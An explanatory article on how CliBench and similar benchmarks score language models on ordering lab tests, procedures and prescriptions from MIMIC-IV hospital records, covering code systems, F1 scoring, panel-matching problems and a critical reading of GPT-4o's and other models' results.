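# Testing language models without fine-tuning on lab test orders, treatment procedures and prescriptions

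## What the three decisions are and how a model is tested on them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to requests. Researchers have tested such models on medicine for several years, mostly with exam questions and cases that call for a diagnosis. But clinicians also decide which laboratory tests to order, which procedures to carry out and which medicines to prescribe. *CLIBENCH* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on all three decisions using real hospital records, and most of the models received no training on the task. Other groups have since built tests of the same decisions in other forms.

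### One patient, three decisions

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two days of painful urination, with a temperature of 39.4 °C and a blood pressure of 82/45. The doctor suspects sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Her low blood pressure suggests septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis.

The doctor first orders lab tests. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggests measuring lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, and recommends blood cultures, which can identify the bacteria. Most doctors would add a blood count, kidney tests and a urine culture. Liver and clotting tests are more a matter of judgement.

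She may then need a procedure. If fluids do not raise her blood pressure, she will need a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Doctors can give it through a central line, a catheter that runs into the large vein just above the heart. She also needs a prescription for an antibiotic. A common choice is ceftriaxone, which a nurse can give into a vein.

A diagnosis usually has one right answer, but an order is a choice of action, and several choices can be equally good. Cefotaxime, for example, is closely related to ceftriaxone and would probably work just as well for her. The SCCM panel suggests starting the vasopressor through a peripheral vein rather than waiting for a central line, but it rates the evidence for this as very low quality. One doctor might place the line in the first hour and another might wait until the next morning, and both could defend the choice.

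Blood cultures should ideally be taken before the first dose of antibiotic, because the drug can kill the bacteria that the culture is meant to find. The antibiotic should ideally follow within an hour of recognising the shock. If her blood pressure had been normal and the infection only a possibility, the panel would have allowed up to three hours, with a rapid investigation first. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit, told CHEST Physician that the 2026 guidance had "backed off a bit" from the rule of antibiotics within the first hour. The right time to give the antibiotic therefore depends partly on how sure the doctor is and which edition of the guidance was current.

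Doctors can also do too much. The panel warns that too much fluid can harm patients, as can too little, and suggests not using antibiotics that cover multidrug-resistant bacteria when the patient's risk of carrying them is low. A central line can injure the lung. The *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual*, part of the payment rules of the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, lists the line among procedures that go with a lung collapse after venous catheterization. Researchers call it an omission when a clinician or a model leaves out something the patient needs, and a commission when either does something harmful or unneeded. An unneeded line or drug reaches the patient as soon as a nurse or doctor carries out the order, while a wrong diagnosis on a list of possibilities may do no damage until somebody acts on it.

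### The models and the records

In a zero-shot test, the model gets instructions and the patient's information, but no worked examples and no training on the task. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of the task or field. A zero-shot test resembles a doctor typing a case into an off-the-shelf model. It also puts the model at a disadvantage that has little to do with medicine, because a model that has never seen a hospital's records cannot know that hospital's routines, such as the standard set of tests on admission.

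General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3, are trained on all kinds of text to handle all kinds of requests. A medical-domain model is a general-purpose model trained further on medical text or medical questions. Meditron, one of the models that Ma and colleagues tested, is Meta's Llama 2 trained further on a medical collection that includes PubMed articles. Either kind can serve as an agent, a model that works in steps and calls tools such as record searches or order forms. In the simplest experiments, the model has no tools and just reads one long text about the patient and writes a list.

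That text usually comes from an electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's or clinic's digital file on a patient, with notes, results, orders and codes. Privacy law keeps most of these files from researchers, which is partly why so many experiments use MIMIC-IV, a de-identified database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that is open to researchers who obtain credentials. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a release with about 365,000 people who came to the hospital's emergency department or intensive care units between 2008 and 2022. CliBench uses an earlier release that stopped at 2019.

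The database has tables of laboratory measurements, prescriptions and clinicians' orders, and its procedure codes come from hospital billing. To hide identities, Johnson and colleagues moved each patient's dates into the future by a random number of days. They used the same shift throughout a patient's file, so two blood tests taken four hours apart are still four hours apart. They did not clean the data, and some implausible values remain. For the woman with septic shock, tables like these would show a lactate result at one time and a dose of ceftriaxone at another, but not the other antibiotics that her doctor would have been equally happy to give.

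### Why exam results do not settle the matter

Language models now do very well on medical exams. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave fourteen models 3,076 questions from four public sets. The two best models correctly answered 94.7% of the questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 87% for human experts. But those questions come with answer options, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) had already objected in *Large Language Models Are Poor Clinical Decision-Makers* that many clinical decisions are open questions with no options to choose from.

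To measure how much the answer options helped, Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them from 2,576 of the questions and had twelve of the models write their own answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Another language model graded the answers, and a human expert agreed with 49 of its verdicts in a sample of 50. Some of the drop may come from the questions themselves, because a question that asks for the best next step may have more than one sound answer once its four options are removed. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

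*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller drop on questions of diagnosis alone, from 76.9% with options to 57.0% without, across seven models and 1,035 cases. The lower figure may be too high, because two resident physicians who reviewed a sample of the answers confirmed only 68.7% of the matches that the automatic judge had accepted. One likely reason for such drops is that recalling an answer is generally harder than recognising it, a point familiar from human exams that *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) applies to language models.

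Multiple-choice tests can still be a fair way to rank models. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tested 23 models on questions about patients' discharge summaries, once with answer options and once in free text. For questions about the content of the summaries, accuracy in the two formats had a correlation of 0.948, so the models that did best with options tended to do best without them. But every model could still be much less accurate without options, so the correlation doesn't show how often the best one is right. The answers to these questions were also in the text the models were given.

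Writing an order is even harder than answering an open exam question, which calls for only one answer. The model has to decide which tests the woman in the emergency department needs without being told how many, and a dangerous test on the list is still a serious error even if the other tests are good choices.

### Marking an order

Researchers have used three kinds of answer key to mark a model's list of orders. The recorded decision is what the patient's record shows the treating clinicians ordered. An expert rating is a clinician's judgement of the model's proposal. A guideline, such as SCCM's, is a published set of recommendations for what a given kind of patient should receive. If the model proposes cefotaxime and the doctor gave ceftriaxone, the proposal is a miss against the recorded decision, but an expert might well accept it.

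Comparison with the record also needs a common vocabulary, since one doctor's "lactate" is another's "lactic acid". Three standard code systems supply it.

LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes) covers laboratory tests. The code 2524-7 is for lactate in serum or plasma, measured in moles per volume. Its full name specifies the substance, the kind of quantity, the timing, the specimen and the scale. Lactate in mass per volume has a separate code, so a model can choose the right test but give the wrong code.

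ICD-10-PCS is the US system for coding procedures on hospital inpatients. The current set has 79,256 codes, according to ACDIS's *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*. Under CMS's *ICD-10-PCS Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting 2026*, every code has seven characters, each for a different feature of the procedure, and a code that lacks any of them is invalid. The woman's central line would be 02HV33Z. According to AAPC's *Insertion of Infusion Device into Superior Vena Cava, Percutaneous Approach 02HV33Z*, an entry in a reference for medical coders, the characters stand in order for medical and surgical (0), heart and great vessels (2), insertion (H), superior vena cava (V), through the skin (3), infusion device (3) and no qualifier (Z). If the tip of the catheter ends up slightly further in, in the right atrium of the heart, the code is 02H633Z. A model that proposes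 the line beforehand can hardly predict which of the two codes will apply.

The ATC (Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical) system covers medicines. A World Health Organization centre in Oslo (WHOCC) maintains it and explains its five levels in *Structure and principles*. In the centre's index, ceftriaxone is J01DD04. It falls under J (anti-infectives for systemic use), J01 (antibacterials), J01D (beta-lactams other than penicillins) and J01DD (third-generation cephalosporins), and the last two digits identify the drug. Cefotaxime, in the same J01DD group, is J01DD01. The code generally leaves out the dose, so a model that named the right drug at ten times the right dose would normally get full marks.

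Because the codes run from broad to narrow, researchers can choose the code level at which to compare them. Ceftriaxone and cefotaxime match at the fourth ATC level, where both are J01DD, but not at the fifth. The same list of orders can therefore score high at the broadest level and low at the narrowest, so a score means little without the level.

Once the model's list and the answer key are both sets of codes, the model is scored by counting matches between them. Precision is the share of the model's items that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the answer key's items that the model listed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that is low if either one is low.

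Precision = shared items ÷ items the model suggested

Recall = shared items ÷ items in the answer key

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the woman's record lists 10 tests, the model suggests 6, and 3 are on both lists. Precision is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 and recall is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30. F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375. To score many patients, Ma and colleagues add up the counts across patients before dividing. This method, called micro-averaging, gives a patient with 80 recorded tests more weight than a patient with 8.

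Precision and recall also reveal how long the model's list was, even where a study does not report it. Both fractions have the number of shared items on top, so that number cancels when one divides recall by precision:

Recall ÷ precision = items the model suggested ÷ items in the answer key

Here 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, and the model's list was indeed six tenths as long as the record's. A ratio below 1 means that the model ordered less than the clinicians did, and a ratio above 1 that it ordered more. (With no shared items at all, both scores are zero and the ratio is undefined.)

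F1 alone does not show this difference. Suppose a second model suggests 20 tests for the same woman, and 6 of them are among the 10 in the record. Its precision is 0.30, its recall 0.60 and its F1 0.40, slightly better than the first model's 0.375. But her doctors did not order 14 of the tests it suggested.

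## How CliBench turns hospital records into three ordering tasks

To test a model on a doctor's first decisions, researchers need to know what the doctor knew at the time. MIMIC-IV's public notes include discharge summaries and radiology reports, but not the admission notes that doctors write on the first day. Ma and colleagues, who built CliBench at the University of California, Los Angeles, therefore had to reconstruct the start of each hospital stay from the discharge summary written at its end.

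### What the model sees

The model gets a patient profile, with basic facts such as age and sex, and an admission record, which is a shortened discharge note. A typical discharge note starts with the patient's complaint, history and examination on arrival, then describes the treatment in hospital, the final diagnoses and the medicines to take home. Ma and colleagues kept only the parts that describe the patient on admission. For the woman with septic shock, the model would read about the painful urination, fever and low blood pressure, but not about the central line or the bacteria that the laboratory later found.

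Some hindsight probably remains in the history, because the doctor who wrote it already knew how the illness had turned out and may have chosen the details accordingly. Histories in discharge notes also often describe what happened in the emergency department. If the woman's history mentioned a high lactate and a first dose of ceftriaxone, the model's task would be easier than that of the doctor who first saw her.

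In the three ordering tasks, the model gets only the patient's profile and admission record. In CliBench's fourth task, diagnosis at discharge, it also gets the laboratory and radiology results from the stay and the patient's earlier diagnoses.

### The first batch of decisions

Ma and colleagues ask the model only for what they call the first batch of decisions. They find the earliest time within 24 hours of admission when the record shows a decision of the relevant type, and the answer key is every decision of that type recorded at that time.

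According to its project page, CliBench leaves out later decisions because doctors make them after seeing the results of earlier ones. The doctors could have taken the same actions in a different order, but the record only has results for the order they followed. Suppose the woman's doctor measured lactate first, saw that it was high and then placed a central line. A model might have asked for a kidney ultrasound first. The record can't show what that ultrasound would have found, so nobody can say what the right next step would have been. On the first batch, the model and the doctor start with roughly the same information.

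According to MIMIC's documentation for *labevents*, its table of laboratory results, the main time recorded for a result is usually when staff took the specimen. Under the rule, the first batch of lab tests is therefore likely to be the tests on specimens taken together, rather than everything the doctor ordered in the first hour. If the woman gave blood at 14:00 and urine at 14:40, her urine test could be missing from the answer key, and a model that sensibly ordered it would lose precision.

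A patient who arrives through the emergency department may have a full set of blood tests hours before the hospital formally admits her. MIMIC-IV's laboratory table includes emergency department tests, according to PhysioNet, which distributes the dataset. If the 24 hours begin at formal admission, her "first" batch may be a second round, ordered by doctors who had already seen the results of the first.

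PhysioNet also lists microbiology cultures as a separate table. CliBench identifies lab tests by LOINC code, and MIMIC's *d_labitems* maps most items in the ordinary laboratory table to LOINC, so the answer key very likely comes from that table. If so, the key leaves out blood cultures, and a model that ordered them for the woman would lose precision even though it followed the sepsis guideline.

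For procedures, the timing is even rougher. MIMIC's *procedures_icd* gives the date of each procedure but no clock time, so the first timestamp identifies only a day. A central line placed at nine in the evening, after a day of tests and fluids, would count as an initial decision. The table also includes only procedures billed by the hospital, not those billed by the provider. MIMIC's *The d_icd_procedures table* explains that the hospital assigns the codes at the end of the stay. The answer key therefore lists the procedures from the first day that the hospital billed for, which is close to a list of the doctor's decisions but not identical to it.

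### The test sets

Each task has its own set of admissions. For each task, the table gives the number of admissions, the average number of recorded items per admission, and the number of different codes or groups that Ma and colleagues distinguish at each of four levels, from broadest (1) to finest (4).

| Task | Admissions | Recorded items, average | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
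| Procedures (ICD-10-PCS) | 1,100 | 2.37 | 18 | 113 | 881 | 85,257 |
| Lab tests (LOINC) | 1,064 | 47.11 | 2 | 5 | 376 | 561 |
| Prescriptions (ATC) | 1,036 | 18.44 | 14 | 17 | 83 | 182 |

Ma and colleagues balanced their sample of admissions so that rarer kinds of case had a larger share than they would in a random sample. This makes the test broader, but it also means that a model's average score does not predict how it would do on the next thousand patients admitted to the Boston hospital.

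The answer keys contain, on average, fewer than three procedures, 18 medicines and 47 lab tests per patient. A model that names only three lab tests can therefore find at most about 6% of an average patient's tests. Hospital doctors usually continue most of the medicines a patient takes at home and add routine items such as painkillers, laxatives and something to prevent blood clots, which helps explain why the first batch of prescriptions is so long.

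### The prompt and the length of the record

The prompt describes the task and instructs the model to keep listing items until it is no longer confident, without specifying how many to list. This is realistic, since no one tells a doctor how many tests to order, but it makes the score depend on each model's threshold for confidence. One model might stop after eight lab tests and another after forty, even if they would rank the tests in the same order.

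Some patient records were too long for some models, so Ma and colleagues cut them to fit. A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The instructions, the patient's record and the model's answer all have to fit into this window. Llama 2 has a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words. GPT-4o has a window of 128,000 tokens, so its records would rarely need cutting. When a model with a small window does worse, it may be partly because it was given less of the patient's record.

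### Matching the model's words to a code

The models answer in ordinary medical language, so Ma and colleagues use sentence embeddings to convert each item into a code. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate program computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program computes embeddings for the model's item and for the description of every code in the pool, then picks the code whose description has the embedding closest to the item's.

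Because a program matches the model's phrases to official descriptions, the models don't have to recite codes, which would test memory more than judgement. The matching works well when the phrase resembles the official description, as "lactate" does. Procedures are harder to match. A doctor would write "central line", but the official description of 02HV33Z is "Insertion of Infusion Device into Superior Vena Cava, Percutaneous Approach", which contains neither word. The program must find that description among 85,257, many of which differ by a single body part or device. It may well pick a similar but wrong one, and the model then loses the point for a sound decision. Nearest-match methods also return a code for almost any phrase, however vague, unless the researchers set a minimum similarity.

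The procedure pool contains more codes than ICD-10-PCS does even today. It probably includes codes from ICD-9, the predecessor of ICD-10, because MIMIC's procedure table uses both systems and the CliBench page describes the expected output as ICD-10-PCS codes "or equivalent concepts". Including the older codes would give the program still more near-duplicates to choose from.

Medicines have the reverse problem, since the record uses many names for one drug. *COVID 19*, a collection of database code for MIMIC, has a file that gathers every administration of enoxaparin, a drug that prevents and treats blood clots. A single ATC code replaces the nine different entries the file has to match, which include the brand name Lovenox and a version of "Enoxaparin" with a stray space at the end.

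But "Enoxaparin (Treatment)" and "Enoxaparin (Prophylaxis)" are separate entries with the same ATC code. A typical dose to prevent clots is 40 mg once a day, while a 70 kg person with a clot would typically get 70 mg twice a day.

### What counts as a match at each level

Ma and colleagues score prescriptions only down to the fourth of the five ATC levels, which they describe as the chemical subgroup. They don't score the dose, route, duration or exact drug, so cefotaxime counts as a match for ceftriaxone.

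The pool sizes suggest that the actual comparison is coarser still. The first-level pool fits ATC's 14 main groups, but the second-level pool has only 17 entries, even though ATC has about 90 therapeutic subgroups at that level and a general hospital uses most of them. These sizes would make sense if the levels were the first one, two, three and four characters of each code, which for ceftriaxone are J, J0, J01 and J01D. The finest comparison would then be at J01D, one step above the chemical subgroup J01DD.

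This is an inference from the counts. If it is right, a model that proposed meropenem for the woman with septic shock would match a record of ceftriaxone, because J01D contains both drugs. Meropenem is a much broader antibiotic that doctors try to keep for resistant bacteria. If the comparison were at J01DD, the same proposal would not match.

Procedure levels also seem to follow the leading characters of the code. The first three characters of the central line's code are 02H, which means inserting something into the heart or great vessels. At that level the exact position of the catheter's tip no longer matters, but inserting a pacemaker lead is also 02H. Each level 3 group covers about 97 full codes on average, and there is no level between these groups and the full codes, so procedures are scored either very leniently or very strictly.

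For lab tests, the broad levels provide almost no information. Level 1 has only two groups, so nearly any list of blood tests will match something in the record. Level 2 has five groups and is not much better. Level 3 has 376, about two thirds of the number at level 4, so most of its groups can contain only one or two tests. Doctors think in units such as a blood count or a set of liver tests, and no level corresponds to these.

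### When the model writes "complete blood count"

A doctor requests a complete blood count with one order, and the laboratory reports all the values together from one tube of blood. Tests that laboratories sell and run as a set like this are called panels.

MIMIC-IV stores each measurement in its own row of the laboratory table, with a specimen number that shows which measurements came from the same sample. The code in *COVID 19* has to reassemble a complete blood count from ten items: hematocrit, hemoglobin, platelets, red cells, white cells and five further measures of the red cells. LOINC has one code for the whole panel, 58410-2, and a reporting guide by CIBMTR (2023), a research centre for blood and marrow transplants, lists component codes for the same ten measurements.

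Suppose the woman's first batch consists of a complete blood count, lactate and creatinine (a measure of kidney function). Her answer key then has 12 items. If a model writes "complete blood count, lactate, creatinine", exactly what her doctor ordered, its score depends on how "complete blood count" is matched to the items in the key.

| Treatment of "complete blood count" | Items from the model | Shared items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
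|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded into its ten components | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matched to one component in the record | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Matched to a code that is not in the record | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Ma and colleagues do not mention expanding panels, and the method they describe gives each of the model's items a single code. CliBench therefore probably scores such an answer as in the second or third row.

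Which of the two applies would depend on whether the pool includes the panel code. The CliBench pool has 561 of LOINC's roughly 100,000 codes, so Ma and colleagues probably took it from tests that appear in MIMIC-IV. In that case the pool is unlikely to include the panel code, because MIMIC stores no such item, and the program would have to pick the single test with the most similar description. If the pool does include the panel code, that code can never match the record at the finest level. Broader levels might not help much either. Find-A-Code's *CBC panel*, an entry in a reference for medical coders, places the panel in a branch called "Hematology and Cell Count Panels", so a panel and its components may not share a group until near the top of the hierarchy.

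A model that wrote "white cells, hemoglobin, platelets, lactate, creatinine" would match five items and get an F1 of 0.59. That is about 1.5 times the score of a model that named the panel and got credit for one component, although the laboratory would probably run the same machine on the same tube of blood for both orders. Neither way of writing the order is wrong. LOINC's *58410-2 CBC panel* lists the white cell count both as a member of several panels and as a test that a doctor can order by itself.

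The effect on the whole test could be large. An average of 47 recorded tests may amount to only about six orders as a doctor would write them, such as a blood count with a breakdown of the white cells, a basic chemistry panel, liver tests, clotting tests and a urine test. If a model named twelve orders for the average patient and each matched a different recorded item, its recall would be only 0.25 and its F1 0.41. A low recall for lab tests in CliBench is therefore weak evidence that a model would leave out tests the patient needs, since the model may only be writing orders the way doctors do.

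Researchers could fix this by applying a list of panels and their components to each answer before scoring. Another test built on MIMIC-IV avoids the problem. According to PhysioNet, software interprets the model's request for an examination and returns the appropriate data from the patient's record, so the wording matters less. But that test covers only four abdominal conditions, while CliBench covers cases from many specialties.

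### The record as an answer key

Even with perfect matching, an equally good alternative to the recorded decision would count as a miss, and an unneeded test would count as correct if the doctors had ordered it. Ma and colleagues restrict the task to the first batch, so nobody has to guess the results of tests that were never done. The scoring still doesn't distinguish a reasonable alternative from a dangerous one, as an expert rating could.

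The record also reflects the medical practice of its time. Because the dates are shifted, a model cannot infer which year's guidance the doctors followed. A model that follows current guidance may lose points where medicine has since changed.

All the patients in CliBench came from one hospital, so its scores don't distinguish good medicine from that hospital's habits, and a zero-shot test gives the model no examples of those habits. Even the number of values in a blood count depends partly on what the laboratory's machine reports. Ma and colleagues stress the range of diseases and specialties in CliBench, which answers the complaint that earlier tests were too narrow, but only records from other hospitals could show how much of a score comes from local habits.

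Another worry is that some developers may have trained their models on MIMIC, including these patients' records. This is less likely than with a public set of exam questions, since researchers need credentials to access MIMIC and may not pass the data on. It can't be ruled out, however, because most developers don't publish full lists of their training data. Leakage would normally raise a model's score, so it could inflate a good result but is unlikely to explain a poor one.

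A more serious gap is that Ma and colleagues did not ask doctors to do the same tasks from the same shortened notes. The answer key can't replace a doctors' score, because the clinicians who made the decisions in it had the patient in front of them, and nobody knows how closely a second doctor would have agreed with them. A model with an F1 of 0.4 is doing rather well if another doctor from the same hospital would reach only 0.5, but it is far behind if that doctor would reach 0.9. A doctor who wrote "complete blood count" would also run into the panel problem, so human scores would help to show how much of the models' shortfall comes from the marking.

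Ma and colleagues tested the models without worked examples partly because many of the models had short context windows. If a patient's record takes 2,000 tokens, two worked examples and the new patient need 6,000, which is more than fits in Llama 2's context window. This reason was already weak in 2024 for models with large windows, and it no longer holds for today's leading models. A new version of CliBench could easily include ten examples.

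A single example would show the model that this hospital's record lists hemoglobin and platelets separately, and that the expected answer has dozens of entries. The model's score might then rise a great deal even if it would order the same blood tests, so a version with examples would partly measure how well the model matches the record's format.

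## What 21 models ordered in CliBench, and where they went wrong

Ma and colleagues tested 21 models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models have long since surpassed them, so these scores don't reflect what current models can do. At the finest code level, OpenAI's GPT-4o had F1 scores of 47.42 on prescriptions, 17.18 on lab tests and 0.67 on procedures, out of 100.

The three tasks differ in how many items the record contains and how many codes there are to choose from, and both greatly affect the score regardless of what the model knows about medicine. So these scores alone don't show that GPT-4o is mediocre at choosing medicines, poor at choosing tests and almost incapable of choosing a procedure.

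### Why every model got nearly full marks on lab tests

At the broadest level, which has only two groups, every model scored about 99.9 on lab tests. The right answer must therefore be nearly the same for every patient. A program that gave this answer each time without reading the record would also score about 99.9, so the result doesn't show whether a model can choose tests. It would also distort the mean of a model's four lab scores by contributing about 25 points.

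The broadest level is more informative for the other two tasks, but still very lenient. All antibiotics, antivirals and vaccines are in ATC group J, so if the woman with septic shock had received ceftriaxone, an HIV drug would count as a match. The procedure levels seem to follow the leading characters of the code. If so, a leg amputation would match her central line, because both codes begin with 0.

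### How long GPT-4o's lists were

GPT-4o's precision and recall show more about its errors than its F1 does. Dividing recall by precision and multiplying by the average number of recorded items gives the average length of its lists. For lab tests this is 12.54 ÷ 27.26 × 47.11, or about 22 items. The last three rows of the table are calculations of this kind, which Ma and colleagues did not publish.

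| GPT-4o at the finest level | Lab tests | Procedures | Prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 17.18 | 0.67 | 47.42 |
| Precision | 27.26 | 0.39 | 55.45 |
| Recall | 12.54 | 2.30 | 41.42 |
| Recorded items per patient | 47.11 | 2.37 | 18.44 |
| Items GPT-4o listed per patient | 21.7 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| Matching items per patient | 5.9 | 0.05 | 7.6 |
| Highest F1 possible with lists that long | 63 | 29 | 86 |

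Each length is the number of distinct codes the matching program produced. If the program converted two of GPT-4o's phrases to the same code, they probably count as one item, so the lists GPT-4o wrote may have been somewhat longer.

GPT-4o listed fewer than half as many lab tests as the record and about six times as many procedures. Its own lists were fairly similar in length, at 14 to 22 items, while the record's averages run from about 2 to 47. GPT-4o may have written lists of a plausible length for each request because it had no information about how many codes this hospital files. The prompt only told it to continue until it was no longer confident, not that the expected answer has two entries in one task and dozens in another. This would explain both gaps more simply than caution about tests and recklessness about procedures.

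The length of the lists explains only part of the low scores. If all 22 of GPT-4o's lab tests had been in the record, its F1 would have been 63, but only about 6 were, and its F1 was 17. Some of the rest may have been tests the doctors ordered later, after seeing the first results. For the woman with septic shock, a model might sensibly add a blood gas, which her doctor requested an hour after the first blood samples. Others may have been cultures, which are probably missing from the answer key, or panels that the program matched to the wrong item.

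Panels alone could account for much of the shortfall. Suppose two of GPT-4o's 22 items were "complete blood count" (ten components) and "basic metabolic panel" (eight), and each matched one recorded test. If the scoring had expanded the panels into their components and the record contained all 18, GPT-4o would have had about 22 matches out of 38 items, and its F1 would have risen from 17 to about 52. This example is hypothetical, but nearly every patient admitted to a hospital has both panels.

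The procedure lists have a different problem because US hospitals generally don't assign procedure codes to routine care such as fluids, and many don't code ordinary X-rays either. A model that lists everything the woman might need could include a central line, an arterial line, a urinary catheter, oxygen, intravenous fluids, a chest X-ray and a kidney ultrasound. Her doctors might well do most of these on the first day, but her record might contain only the central line. The score would then count the extra items as commissions, although most of them are harmless and some are standard care.

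Even so, GPT-4o's F1 would have been 29 if its 14 suggestions had included every recorded procedure. It found only about one in 43 recorded procedures, so the most important question is why the right ones didn't match, and the length of the lists matters less.

GPT-4o prescribed about three quarters as many medicines as the record listed, and more than half of those it prescribed matched. It missed about 11 of the 18 recorded medicines per patient. Some of the missed medicines were probably routine additions such as laxatives.

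Some of the matches may have required little judgement. If the admission record lists the medicines a patient takes at home, a model can copy them, and most will match. If the woman already takes a statin and a thyroid hormone, a model that copied both but chose the wrong antibiotic would have two matches out of three, even though her life depends on the antibiotic. The score gives every item the same weight, so it can't distinguish this model from one that chose the right antibiotic and forgot the statin.

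### Do models know less about tests and procedures?

Ma and colleagues conclude that the models know less about procedures and lab tests than about the other decisions. The scores are consistent with this conclusion, but the tasks differ too much for the scores to establish it.

One difference is the size of the pools of codes. A program that picked codes from each pool at random would have an expected precision equal to the average number of recorded items divided by the size of the pool. A program that listed every code in the pool for every patient would have the same precision and a recall of 100. The table shows how much pool size matters by comparing GPT-4o with these two baselines, which are again calculations.

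| Task | Codes in the pool | Precision of random picks | GPT-4o's precision | F1 of listing every code | GPT-4o's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 561 | 8.4 | 27.26 | 15.5 | 17.18 |
| Procedures | 85,257 | 0.003 | 0.39 | 0.006 | 0.67 |
| Prescriptions | 182 | 10.1 | 55.45 | 18.4 | 47.42 |

A random pick is about 3,000 times as likely to be right for a lab test as for a procedure. GPT-4o's precision was about 140 times that of random picks for procedures, compared with about 3 times for lab tests and 5 times for prescriptions. These ratios don't show that GPT-4o is good at procedures, because even a perfect list of lab tests would be only 12 times as precise as random picks, and most of the 85,257 procedure codes are so rare that ruling them out takes little skill. But the ranking of the tasks depends on how one adjusts for the number of options, so the raw scores can't show which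 kind of decision the models are best at.

A program that ordered all 561 lab tests for every patient would have had an F1 of 15.5, only about two points below GPT-4o. No doctor would accept such an order, and GPT-4o's much shorter lists were more sensible. F1 hardly distinguishes the two because the recorded lists are so long that a model can gain about as much from listing more tests as from choosing better ones.

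A more useful baseline would be to order the same 47 tests for every patient, choosing those the Boston hospital most often runs first. Most people admitted to a hospital get a blood count and basic chemistry tests, so this baseline would probably have scored higher than all the models. If it did, the lab task would mainly measure knowledge of the hospital's routine.

At the "finest level", procedures are scored on the exact code but prescriptions only on the drug group. If the prescription task required the exact drug, dose and route, GPT-4o's score of 47.42 would certainly fall, probably by a lot. The procedure score would rise if the scoring ignored the position of the catheter's tip.

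EHR-Bench, another test built on MIMIC-IV, makes the pools more equal. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *EHR-R1*, with 42 tasks, 24 of which ask for the next decision in a patient's care. They gave each model not trained on hospital records a list of candidates containing the true answers and 100 random labels from the same task. With CliBench's answer keys, random picks from such a list would be right about 32% of the time for lab tests, 16% for prescriptions and 2% for procedures. The gap between lab tests and procedures would shrink from about 3,000-fold to 14-fold.

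The candidate list also removes the problem of wording, since the model chooses from labels taken from the record. GPT-4o still averaged an F1 of only 31.55 on the 24 decision tasks. These include transfers and intensive care events as well as tests, procedures and medicines, so the figure can't be compared directly with CliBench's. Still, the low score suggests that huge pools of options and trouble matching the model's wording to the record's are unlikely to be the only reasons models disagree with the record.

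EHR-R1-72B, which Liao and colleagues trained on a large set of cases from the same database, did far better. It averaged 67.44, while Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model of the same size from Alibaba, averaged 35.35. The hospital's records thus contain patterns that a model can learn but doesn't get from general training. Some of these patterns may be medical knowledge, but many are probably habits, such as which tests the hospital runs together and what usually appears next in its files.

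Ma and colleagues may still be right that the models had less knowledge of tests and procedures. Medical textbooks and websites discuss drug treatment at length but probably devote less space to the exact set of blood tests to request on admission. Checking this would require doctors to judge whether GPT-4o's 22 tests and 14 procedures were reasonable for each patient.

### Does a larger model do better?

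Ma and colleagues also conclude that larger models have no advantage on procedures and lab tests. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the values adjusted in training. Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B has about 3 billion, few enough to run on a good phone. It scored 21.83 on lab tests at the finest level, better than GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct.

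This result suggests that the lab score depends heavily on something other than medical knowledge, such as the length of the list, because GPT-4o is much better than the 3B model at answering medical questions. F1 is twice the number of shared items divided by the total length of the two lists. If GPT-4o had kept the same precision but listed 32 tests per patient instead of 22, its F1 would also have been 21.83. A model could therefore take the lead by listing ten more tests per patient, without choosing them any better.

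The small model had other advantages over the larger versions of Llama 3. Llama 3.2 has a context window of 128,000 tokens, compared with 8,192 for the larger models, so Ma and colleagues would have had to shorten fewer of its records. Meta also trained the 3B model partly on the outputs of larger Llama models, so it isn't a pure example of what a small model can learn by itself. Neither point explains why it beat GPT-4o, whose window is just as large.

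The 3B result therefore weakens Ma and colleagues' conclusions that models' knowledge of lab tests is weak and that it doesn't grow with model size. If the smallest of these five models can have the best score, the score is a poor measure of that knowledge.

EHR-Bench gives some independent support to the idea that size isn't decisive. Qwen2.5-72B had the best average on the decision tasks of the models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B, a newer and larger model from the same company, averaged 34.18, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, averaged 29.74. Both larger models also write out their reasoning before answering. Liao and colleagues take this to mean that general reasoning is of limited use for hospital records unless closely combined with medical knowledge. Another possible explanation is that reasoning leads a model towards what the patient should get, while the answer key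 contains what the hospital actually did next.

These models differ in age, developer and training as well as size. *ClinSeekAgent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner comparison of two Qwen3.5 models on AgentEHR-Bench, a related test in which the model has to search the patient's record itself. The model with 397 billion parameters had an average F1 of 28.1, against 19.5 for the one with 35 billion. Size helped here, although part of the gain may come from better searching. Fine-tuning on examples of a stronger model's work helped more, raising the smaller model's score to 35.6.

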